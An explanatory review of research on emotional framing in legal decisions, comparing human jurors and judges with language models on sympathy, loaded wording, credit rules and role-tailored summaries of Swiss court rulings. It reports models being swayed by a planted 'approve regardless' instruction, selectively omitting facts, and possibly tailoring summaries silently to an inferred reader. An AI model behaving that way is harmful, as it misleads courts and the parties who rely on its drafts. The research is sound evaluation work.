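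The best-known experiment on the effect of a single word measured speed estimates and memory, not verdicts. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average answer was about 41 miles per hour for "smashed" and 32 for "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students watched one film and returned a week later to answer whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

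The verb's effect may have little to do with emotion, although an h of 0.44 is large for a one-word change. "Smashed" implies a faster collision than "hit", which in this case was false information. The students had also seen the accident, and the verb distorted their memory of it. This is a reason to worry about witnesses or officers reading an AI draft about an event they saw. A juror or judge has no memory of the event to distort, but "smashed" could still mislead them about the speed.

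### When a language model adds the emotion

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with 200 short arguments from teaching materials, each containing a fallacy, or flaw in reasoning. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story or vivid image, or by swapping in loaded words. Three people, all native English speakers with some higher education, read each argument, named any fallacy they saw, chose the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

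Readers recognised the fallacies less well in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments in which readers saw any fallacy fell less, from about 91% to 86%. Loaded words reduced recognition the most for three of the four models, even though they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story or image leaves the faulty argument intact, while loaded words spread through it and make the fault harder to see.

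Yet readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, and they found most of the arguments, emotional or not, entirely unconvincing. So emotional wording weakened readers' analysis in the experiment, with little sign that it changed their minds. Weaker analysis could still matter for a legal reader, since much of a judge's work is spotting where an argument fails.

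Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning. In an initial check of eight models, the rewriting kept the original fallacy in 89% of cases. The researchers then chose the models and methods that preserved it best, but some altered arguments probably remained, and a reader who labelled one of those correctly would have been marked wrong. One published example changes people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it, which alters the claim as well as making it more emotional. The study had no emotional versions written by people, so it is not evidence that a model's loaded language is worse than a lawyer's.

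The results for particular emotions are harder to interpret. Readers who felt fear did much worse at naming fallacies than readers who felt nothing (0.283 against 0.437), and those who felt sadness also did worse, though that difference was marginal. But Maroney describes research in which mock jurors whom researchers had made sad were better than others at finding inconsistencies in testimony. The source of the sadness may explain the difference. Readers in Chen and colleagues' study reported their own reactions, and someone who feels sad about an argument's conclusion may already have half accepted it.

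### Why instructions to disregard often fail

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, which the law bars them from using, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence.

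*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) reviews several possible reasons why jurors may not disregard evidence when told to. They may be unable to remove a fact once it has become part of their picture of the case. Trying to suppress a thought can also make it come to mind more easily. Jurors may also resent the order, or care more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rule.

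Their own experiments give some support to the last of these. The 1,432 American participants judged a deliberately ambiguous case against a man accused of theft and, in some versions, arson. A phone call police had recorded without authorisation made them much more likely to find the man guilty. His criminal record, which American law usually keeps from jurors because it might prejudice them, made no significant difference in repeated tests. One explanation is that participants used the evidence that seemed most informative about this particular crime. The researchers also tried four remedies, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. One was a cash bonus for reaching the same verdict as people who had not heard the evidence.

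In *Judgmental Biases Produced by Instructions to Disregard* (1997), Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan gave mock jurors damaging information about a defendant in either an emotional or an unemotional version. Jurors told to ignore the emotional version judged the defendant more harshly than jurors who were free to use it. This fits the idea that suppressing a thought makes it return, and suggests that strong feeling strengthens this effect.

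Steblay and colleagues' meta-analysis measured the effect of inadmissible evidence, so it is less relevant to tone than AI papers suggest when they cite it as a human benchmark for emotional framing. An illegally recorded confession gives a juror a good reason to think the defendant guilty, but the word "savagely" in a summary gives almost none. People might therefore find tone easier to set aside than a confession, if they notice it. Jurors in those studies also received instructions on exactly what to ignore, which a judge reading a slanted summary does not get.

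Better instructions may work when jurors know exactly what to disregard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four measures together: making mock jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, asking them to commit to doing so, and having them write advice for future jurors. These jurors convicted less often than those given only the standard instruction. A court could adapt parts of this approach for AI summaries, for instance by warning judges about a particular tool's known tendencies, but someone would first have to measure those tendencies.

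### Deliberation and the case against tone alone

Group discussion might weaken the effect of emotion, since jurors can challenge each other's reasons, or strengthen it, as feelings spread and jurors defend their first reactions. Van Doorn and colleagues raise both possibilities and leave the question open, because the experiments they reviewed measured individual decisions.

Myers and Arbuthnot's experiment with 416 students may not support the second possibility. They found no link between a victim impact statement and the sentences jurors chose before deliberating, but a 37-point gap afterwards. However, Deise and Paternoster report that jurors watched the sentencing hearing, with or without the statement, only after their jury had convicted. If that is right, jurors gave their earlier answers before any of them had seen the statement, and deliberation did not cause the change. Jurors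 who sat together also influenced each other, so the experiment produced far fewer than 416 independent results.

Even if deliberation helps, most judges who read an AI summary read it alone. Appeal judges deliberate in panels, but if they have all read the same summary, they may all be biased in the same direction, and discussion exposes people's differences better than their shared errors.

The evidence does not yet show that stronger written wording, with the facts held constant, reliably changes verdicts, but it does not show that wording has no effect either. Detecting a small effect (h = 0.2) would take about 390 readers for each version of a text, and Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had about 51. Mock jurors may also react differently from real ones. Maroney notes that real jurors see a mixture of emotional and dull evidence over days or weeks, which should dilute the influence of any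 one item, but that real suffering may affect them more than an invented case does. For now, controlling tone in AI drafts is more a precaution than a proven need, and there is better evidence for checking which facts a draft includes.

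## Whether language models respond to sympathy: a war-crimes appeal and a test of eight models

When a language model drafts a summary or memo, it processes the emotional material in the file before any judge does. If that material shifts the model's output, the draft can pass the shift on to the judge even when its tone is calm. Researchers have mostly tested for such shifts by asking models to decide cases, because a ruling is easier to score than a paragraph.

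### A war-crimes appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) based the war-crimes experiment mentioned earlier, from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, on a real appeal. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, of aiding crimes that Bosnian Serb forces committed against Muslim civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes. The tribunal's appeal judges held that it did and overturned the conviction.

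The experiment used two versions of the defendant and two of the precedent, making four combinations. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent, an earlier decision of the same tribunal, either required proof of specific direction, which supported reversal, or rejected that requirement, which supported the conviction. It did not bind the judges, but a judge who values consistency would normally give it some weight.

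Spamann and Klöhn gave each federal judge 55 minutes with the case. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges were much more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. The researchers later gave the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the students followed the precedent and showed no strong response to the defendant.

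In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, changing only the number that fixes the model's random choices, for a total of 100 rulings. The table shows the share of rulings in each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report between groups.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
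|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges' percentages come from very small groups. They imply that when the precedent supported the conviction, 4 of 10 judges upheld it for Horvat and all 7 did for Vuković. When the precedent supported reversal, the rates were nearly equal, at 5 of 6 for Horvat and 7 of 8 for Vuković. The sympathy effect therefore depends almost entirely on the ten judges who considered Horvat's appeal with a precedent supporting conviction. Across both precedents, the judges upheld Horvat's conviction 56% of the time and Vuković's 93% of the time. This 37-point gap is a Cohen's h of about 0.9, but with so few judges the true value could be from about 0.2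 to 1.6. The 2016 abstract gives a gap of 45%, from 32 judges.

The judges were also twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent was against it as when the precedent supported it, which neither sympathy nor respect for precedent explains. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own rulings, and Spamann and Klöhn had to correct the data. The experiment is better evidence that these judges did not simply apply the precedent than of how much sympathy moves judges in general.

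GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it did not. The defendant's character made little difference. The model upheld 90% of convictions for Horvat and 84% for Vuković, a gap that could easily be due to chance, whereas the judges upheld Vuković's conviction more often. Posner and Saran call the model a "formalist", meaning that it follows legal rules and disregards everything else. A "realist" also gives weight to policy, morality and the people involved.

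That label is a little generous to GPT-4o, which upheld three-quarters of the convictions that should have been reversed under the precedent, compared with about 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards upholding because appeal courts uphold most decisions and its training text reflects this. When they later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, the overall pattern held, but 24 runs produced a different ruling. That inconsistency would matter to a defendant, who gets only one ruling.

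### Attempts to make the model weigh sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried several prompts to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three of the versions and 17 in the fourth. When they told it to take sympathy into account because real judges do, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. Posner and Saran also reworded the instruction twice, once to address remorse, and tried telling the model to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment. None of these changes worked any better.

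Another attempt used Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), a classic legal puzzle in which trapped cavers kill and eat a companion and five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of Fuller's judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Under the realist instruction, it gave the same ruling but wrote less legalistic reasons, citing the realities of modern warfare and the need for accountability. The instruction changed the prose but not the ruling, which is perhaps the paper's most useful result for drafting tools.

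Only one prompt produced a measurable sympathy effect. In it, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. They write that this made the model more like a human judge. But by their description, the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Either their description swaps the two defendants or the model did not behave like the judges.

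### Later models and a car accident

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times, twice with GPT-4o at other settings and twice with each of six other models. In all but the two GPT-4.1 runs, the rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

The results on sympathy were less uniform. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, and some other models also used summaries. None of the six runs with summaries showed a sympathy effect, but four of the eight runs with full documents did. Three of those four favored the sympathetic defendant. The other, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored the unsympathetic one, but that effect disappeared when the researchers changed the model's randomness setting.

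Posner and Saran say that the subtle details that made the defendants more or less likeable appeared only in the statement of agreed facts and the briefs. GPT-4o received both word for word, so their suggestion that the summaries had stripped out those details does not fit their account of the design. The models that could read everything were different models, and that alone may explain the difference in results.

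Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the group, followed the precedent and showed no sympathy effect at either setting. Posner and Saran class it as closer to the students than to the judges, but its rulings still differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60.

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a similar result in a more ordinary case. In its experiment, 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would have let her collect the full $750,000 from the friend who was driving. Depending on the version, the judge had to apply either the law of the state where the accident happened or that of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took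 to be the one where both friends lived. The researchers also made one of the two friends more likeable, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave this case to GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between the two states at random. Some of the judges' "errors" may be legitimate, because the "most significant relationship" standard leaves room for judgment.

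The design balanced sympathy against the law, so a model that always follows the law cannot show a sympathy effect. The judges showed no sympathy effect either. The case is therefore evidence that GPT-5 applies a legal rule more reliably than judges working under time pressure, but not that it resists sympathy better. Taken together, the checks suggest that the stronger recent models respond little to a likeable party when the law is clear, and that at least one earlier model responded more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already have successors.

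### Eight models and a credit score

The court experiments changed facts about a person. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, came closer to testing emotion by itself. They used a matched-pair test, which changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several smaller open models, on nine cases covering student grade appeals, loans and emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency).

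One case concerns a mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672, where the lender's rules require at least 680. Each model saw three kinds of prompt:

- **Emotional:** the applicant adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, so the correct answer is to deny the loan.
- **Neutral:** a passage of the same length, within 10%, replaces the story and describes something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. The correct answer is still to deny.
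- **Changed evidence:** the score rises to 700, so the correct answer is to approve.

The neutral passage controls for the effect of adding any text, whatever it says. The changed-evidence prompt checks that the model can change its answer, since a model that denied every loan would otherwise seem unaffected by emotion. Chun and Elkins also varied the strength of the emotion and wrote each story in both fluent and broken English.

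Their main measure is decision drift, the change in the rate of a given ruling when emotional text replaces neutral text of the same length:

Δ = p(emotional) − p(neutral)

Here each p is the share of answers that approve the request. If a model approved 36 of 100 emotional requests and 33 of 100 neutral ones, the drift would be +3 percentage points. Drift can miss some changes, because ten switches to approval and ten to denial cancel out. The flip rate catches these by counting the matched pairs in which the two answers differ, in either direction. The third measure, entropy, captures how unpredictable the answers are. With two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when a model always answers the same way, to 1 bit, when it splits evenly:

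H = −Σ p log₂ p

A story could make a model waver without pushing it either way, and entropy would then rise while drift stayed at zero.

None of the three changed much. Over 16,564 valid answers, the drift was −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4), which Chun and Elkins convert to an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.003. The answers differed in 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%): 88 switched towards approval and 106 towards denial, about what random variation would produce. Entropy rose by 0.008 bits. More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones.

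The models detected the stories. Chun and Elkins asked each model to list the material it had ignored, and over half of the lists in the emotional version included things such as hardship or distress. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, mentioned the story and dismissed it as irrelevant in every emotional case.

One of the neutral passages that Chun and Elkins print thanks the official and asks for a decision "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules", which is closer to a plea for strictness than to a neutral description of, say, a garden. This flaw does not undermine the result, because any influence the passage had should have widened the gap between the emotional and neutral versions, and there was still no gap.

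The changed-evidence check is a more serious weakness. The models gave the right new answer 97% to 100% of the time in four loan and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals about documentation. A model that often misses a decisive change in the evidence could also appear unmoved by a story because it is insensitive to changes in the case generally. The grade appeals most resemble legal work, because they require deciding whether a document is good enough.

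### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins conclude that the models are about 100 times less sensitive to emotional framing than people, for whom they give a range of h from 0.3 to 0.8. This is the paper's weakest claim, because no people took the nine tests. The human range comes from other experiments, many about how people choose between gambles, and the legal part of it comes from Steblay and colleagues' meta-analysis on inadmissible evidence. A loan officer asked whether 672 is less than 680 might also show no drift. Chun and Elkins accept that a human study on identical cases is the most important next step.

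The figure of 100 is also very sensitive to small changes in the divisor, because it comes from dividing 0.3 by 0.003. At the edge of the 95% interval, a drift of 1.7 points corresponds to an h of about 0.04, which would make the lowest human figure only about eight times as large.

### What happened without the instruction to ignore the story

A natural objection is that the main prompt labelled the story inadmissible and told the model to ignore it, so the experiment measured obedience. Chun and Elkins anticipated this and ran many variants, of which these bear most on the point:

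| Version | Drift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against such stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Stories that another AI model wrote to be persuasive | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Borderline grade appeal | +8.2 | −1.5 to +17.9 |
| Immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

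Removing the instruction made no significant difference, but the rules in that variant still declared hardship stories inadmissible, so the model kept some guidance. The next row is a tougher test, because the researchers deleted those rules and put the story among the admissible facts. The drift was still not statistically significant, but its interval extends to almost 6 points, and Chun and Elkins treat only shifts below 3 points as negligible. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one that a court would care about.

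The borderline grade appeal asked whether a student who had finished 40% of an assignment had made "substantial progress". Most models barely reacted to the emotional story, but approvals rose by 50 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and by 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. With 20 answers per version, a 50-point rise means about ten extra approvals. The Llama shift was the largest among many comparisons, and some large shifts will occur by chance, so Chun and Elkins rightly treat it as something to investigate further. Still, the largest shift appeared where the rule was vague.

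The immigration cases covered matters such as asylum deadlines and how much time an applicant for citizenship must have spent in the country. The shift in these cases was small but statistically clear, at about eight extra approvals per 1,000 decisions. The main test could have missed a shift of that size, since 0.8 percentage points lies well inside its interval. The effect varied widely by case and by model. A late asylum claim with a story of torture and persecution produced no shift in any model, while the citizenship case produced a shift of 2.1 points. Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points across the five cases.

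Chun and Elkins left out immigration rules with waivers or exceptions that a hardship story could legitimately trigger. This made the results easier to interpret but the cases less like real legal work, in which a lawyer with a sympathetic client spends much of the time looking for such an exception.

The researchers also put a blunt order to approve regardless at the top of the prompt. The approval rate rose from 34% to 85%, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected. The order wasn't part of the applicant's story, so the result doesn't show that a litigant could do the same. But it does show that models that resist emotional appeals can still be swayed in other ways.

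### From clear rules to sentencing and credibility

The threshold of 680 requires no interpretation, unlike the close legal questions that Wistrich and colleagues put to judges. Chun and Elkins' null result is therefore consistent with the gaps in the judges' decisions.

In the loan case, the ideal drift is zero because the story has no bearing on the rule. Sentencing also differs in this respect, because a court may have to consider remorse or the harm to a victim. A model that gave the same sentence with and without that material would be making a mistake. Measuring drift would then require agreement on how large the change should be, and no formula supplies that. Drift is even harder to measure when a court is judging credibility, because the emotional content of a statement may be part of what it has to assess.

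The length of a prison sentence is also a number, and irrelevant numbers can affect models' answers. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a figure one has just seen. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes mixed evidence on it. Some researchers found less anchoring in larger models and those that reason step by step, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor. Anchors are not emotional, but Lou and Sun's finding is a reason not to assume that telling a model to disregard something works as well when the answer is a number of months as when it is yes or no.

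### Evidence that source, moral framing and tone do move models

Chun and Elkins do not claim that models resist every kind of framing, and they point to two counterexamples. Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four models largely agreed in their judgments of texts when they had no information about the source, but judged the texts very differently when the prompt attributed them to, for instance, "a person from China". Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models facing moral dilemmas had a stronger bias against taking action than people do. Case files also label their sources, and a label such as "the defendant's brief" might have a similar effect, though neither experiment tested that.

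A passage's tone can also be associated with how accurately a model answers questions about it. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, unemotional factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. The model answered 48% correctly for neutral passages, 39% for excited or sarcastic ones, 34% for sad or fearful ones and 31% for angry ones. The difference between neutral and angry passages is a Cohen's h of 0.35. Training the model on this kind of question raised its scores for every tone, but it still scored highest on neutral passages.

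Reichman and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word of a text when processing another. A separate program could identify a passage's emotion 86% of the time from these weights alone. The weights also helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly. It tended to do so when attention from the words of the answer was sharply focused. This suggests that an emotional tone spreads or shifts the model's attention, making it more likely to miss the relevant words. But the evidence is correlational. The passages were not the same facts retold in different tones, so the neutral ones may have been easier. The model also had 8 billion parameters, which makes it a poor guide to the systems that courts can buy now.

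Even so, this experiment is closer to drafting than the loan cases are. A summariser must find facts in a text before it can report them, and an error at that stage would leave the judge with a missing or wrong fact in a summary that showed no sign of emotion.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Cho-Ying Wu, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. A human expert had ranked the possible verdicts by severity from 0 to 15. In most cases (68% to 86%, depending on the model), the statement did not change the severity of the verdict. On average, it made 15 of the 20 models harsher, though never by more than 0.6 points. GPT-5.5 became harsher by 0.1 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, while Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient by 0.5.

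These shifts cannot be attributed to emotion alone. In one of Wu's examples, a woman who stabbed her partner tells the jury that she was terrified and that he had come at her with a bottle. The bottle is evidence of self-defence, but it also gives a juror a claim to disbelieve, which may be why so many of the models became harsher. Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, because models' answers vary from run to run. Still, verdicts changed far more often in this experiment, which used open-ended criminal cases and recent models, than in Chun and Elkins' rule-bound cases, where 2.9% of answers flipped.

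### Steady rulings and slanted prose

A model could give the same ruling on both versions of a case and still describe the parties differently. Drift, flip rate and entropy would all be zero if it denied the loan each time, even if it called one applicant "desperate" and the other "ineligible".

Chun and Elkins searched the models' reasons for 847 words typical of the emotional stories and found none. That is encouraging, but the models had to answer on a form with spaces for a decision, rule numbers and lists of facts, which left hardly any room for tone. When the models could answer in free text, Chun and Elkins compared the decisions and not the language.

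In the war-crimes case, the realist instruction changed the character of GPT-4o's reasons but not its rulings. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' rulings varied with the defendant, although their written reasons never mentioned his character and discussed precedent, other legal points and policy. Sympathy can therefore influence a ruling without appearing in the reasons, and a model whose rulings stay the same may still write reasons that are not even-handed. A court that wants to know about the tone of an AI tool that only drafts would have to test the text, because the tool makes no rulings.

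### Formalism as a virtue and as a defect

If models do follow the law and disregard the person, that may be what a court should want. Two defendants with the same legal case would get the same result, even if one was more likeable. Posner and Saran illustrate this advantage with a study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also weighed the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model that predicted risk from the same information could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

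But that example favors a narrow tool, since few legal questions come down to predicting one quantity. Posner and Saran lean towards the other reading. They argue that law is always incomplete, and that judges who depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result help keep the law workable and acceptable to the public. Judges also differ from one another, which exposes the law to more than one way of thinking. On this view, a model that never departs from a rule is dangerous however accurate it is. *Silicon Formalism* even suggests that such formalism could threaten the rule of law.

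They also argue that GPT-4o is the worse judge because it ruled like the students, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. A column under the byline of Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, reports that this passage "cracked us up". The argument is weak, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work and still better at applying an unfamiliar precedent in under an hour. The professionals in this case also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which is hard to attribute to experience or wisdom.

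Which reading is right depends partly on the task. For the credit score, departing from the rule out of sympathy would be unfair to the next applicant with a 672 and a less moving story. In sentencing, disregarding the person would leave out part of what the court is legally required to weigh. It could also do harm in a research memo, where a model that treats the human facts as irrelevant might omit them before the judge can decide whether they matter. GPT-4o's explanations suggest this risk, since 99% cited precedent and none discussed policy, compared with 16% of the judges' and 63% of the students'.

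A model trained to rule more like the real judges in the war-crimes case would have to respond to the defendant's character and then write reasons that discuss only the law. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept an AI judge that concealed the basis of its decisions.

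## AI summaries of Swiss court decisions written for different legal roles

A calm text can still sway its reader through the facts it includes, puts first or leaves out, as with the two summaries of curbside voting that Rodriguez compared. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which facts were left out.

In a Swiss immigration case, a Serbian man's residence permit ran out at the end of 2005. He said he could not leave in time because his passport renewal was delayed. When he went to his local municipal office in January 2006, officials arrested him, told him they would report him for illegal residence, and deported him. In September a district office sentenced him to 30 days in prison by penal order, a conviction without trial that becomes final unless the person objects in time. The office had no address for him, so it published the order in the official gazette. When he returned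 in 2011, officials took him straight to prison.

He asked for a new chance to object. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused because the law allows this only for people who bear no fault at all for missing the deadline. His earlier dealings with the authorities should have led him to expect an order, the court found. It conceded that officials could have told him to leave an address and warned him what would happen if he didn't.

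*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) includes nine summaries of this decision. One comes from Swissblawg, a blog on which legal experts summarise Swiss rulings. Two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote four of the others, one for a judge, one for a prosecutor, one for a defence lawyer and one for no particular reader. The table shows which summaries mention each of three facts that favour the man.

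| Summary | Officials could have warned him | Passport problem | He went to the office himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | Yes | No | No |
| No role, o1 | No | No | No |
| No role, Llama | No | Yes | No |
| Judge, o1 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge, Llama | No | Yes | No |
| Prosecutor, o1 | No | No | No |
| Prosecutor, Llama | No | Yes | No |
| Defence lawyer, o1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defence lawyer, Llama | Yes | Yes | No |

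Only the experts' summary and the two for the defence include the court's one criticism of the authorities. Both summaries for a judge leave it out, although the prompt included an instruction to be impartial. o1 also wrote in its summary for a prosecutor that the man gave no address despite "official indications", which could make a reader think that officials had told him to leave one. None of the summaries mentions that he had gone to the municipal office himself, and o1's summary for a judge reads as if the municipal authorities had caught him.

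Some of the changes help the man. The court reported the passport delay as his account, but four of the nine summaries, including both written for a judge, state it as fact. All nine are calm in tone.

### How the researchers tested 200 decisions

Cho and colleagues randomly selected 200 German-language decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law, each with a Swissblawg summary for comparison. Each model wrote four summaries of every decision, for a total of 1,600. In private-law cases, lawyers for the two sides replaced the prosecutor and the defence.

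The prompts reflected each role's duties under Swiss law. The prompt with no role requested only a summary. The judge's prompt added a duty to decide impartially, and the prosecutor's added a duty to consider facts for and against the accused. Both then requested the facts, followed by the legal argument. The defence lawyer's prompt called for arguments that would help a client in a similar position, facts to support them, and replies to likely counterarguments. It did not call for a complete account of the case, so a model that left out unhelpful facts was partly following the prompt.

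In a first check, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compared o1's summaries with the experts' and scored the bias in what each left out from 0 (none) to 10. Summaries for a judge averaged 6.5, those for a prosecutor 6.6, and those for the defence and the private-law lawyers about 7.0. The differences between roles are statistically clear but small compared with the 6.5 for the judge, the impartial role. Scores were probably high for every role because the method counted any departure from the blog's selection as an omission. The prompt also told o3-mini that the experts' summary was neutral and that the other was "tailored to support" the named role. Labels about a text's source can change how models judge it, so some of the difference may come from the label.

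The main test did not use these labels. A model listed every relevant fact in the decision and marked each as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for the defence (in private law, for the plaintiff). GPT-4o or a version of DeepSeek R1 then checked which facts appeared in each summary. The researchers did the same for the court's legal reasoning. Favorability is the difference between two shares:

favorability = share of favorable items included − share of unfavorable items included

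A summary with 60% of the facts that help the defence and 55% of those that hurt it would score +5 percentage points.

### Small scores and strong impressions

Summaries for lawyers on either side generally included fewer facts than those for a judge or for no one in particular. In criminal cases, o1's defence summaries were the longest, averaging 670 words against 380 for a judge, so lack of space does not explain the missing facts. The favorability scores differed much less. Each pair in the table gives the score from GPT-4o's grading first and DeepSeek's second, in percentage points.

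| Criminal cases, summary for | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |
| Legal experts' summary | +1.2 / +4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 |

The scores give only weak support to Cho and colleagues' description of the pattern for facts as strong and consistent. Defence summaries scored only one or two points above prosecution summaries. They scored the same as the experts' summaries and lower than those written for no role. Changing the combination of models typically changed a score by more than the gap between defence and prosecution. In private law, the two graders disagreed about whether summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer favoured the plaintiff.

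The evidence of a tilt is better for the reasoning, where both graders scored the defence summaries about seven points higher than the prosecution summaries. All the reasoning scores are negative, probably because the prosecution won 57% of these cases and a summary of a ruling has to give the court's reasons.

The human evaluation gives a different impression. Three people with Swiss legal training rated nine summaries of each of ten decisions. They judged all of o1's summaries for the defence favorable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its summaries for the prosecution. They found that summaries for lawyers covered fewer facts, which matched the software's results. But only five of the ten cases were criminal, and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on how well summaries covered the facts was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.90, so it may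 have been no better than chance.

People saw a strong tilt where the fact count found almost none, partly because the defence summaries refer to "our client" or "my client", which reveals the role. Another reason is that the fact count gives every fact the same weight wherever it appears. A summary that opens with one side's arguments and mentions the other side's only to rebut them could therefore score close to zero, and a court that relied on the fact count alone would miss the tilt.

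The experts' summaries reused more of the court's own phrases than any model's did. Of the AI summaries, those for judges and prosecutors stayed closest to the court's wording. Quoting is a simple way to preserve a source's tone, and in the immigration case the experts kept the court's criticism of officials by quoting the passage.

Cho and colleagues conclude that selection persisted "even when prompts include balancing instructions". But they never ran the judge's or prosecutor's prompt without its balancing instruction, so they cannot say how much the instruction helped. The closest comparison is between the judge's prompt and the plain request for a summary, though the two also differed in format. Summaries from the judge's prompt were about two points closer to balance on facts but about three points further from it on reasoning.

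These summaries are of finished rulings, in which a court has already decided which facts matter. A model summarising raw testimony has more to choose from, so the effects could be larger.

### When the system infers who is reading

A defence lawyer who asks for a defence summary knows it is one-sided. Cho and colleagues worry more about systems that infer the reader's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without notice, which they call "stakeholder drift bias". They did not test for it, since every prompt in their experiment either stated the role or left it out.

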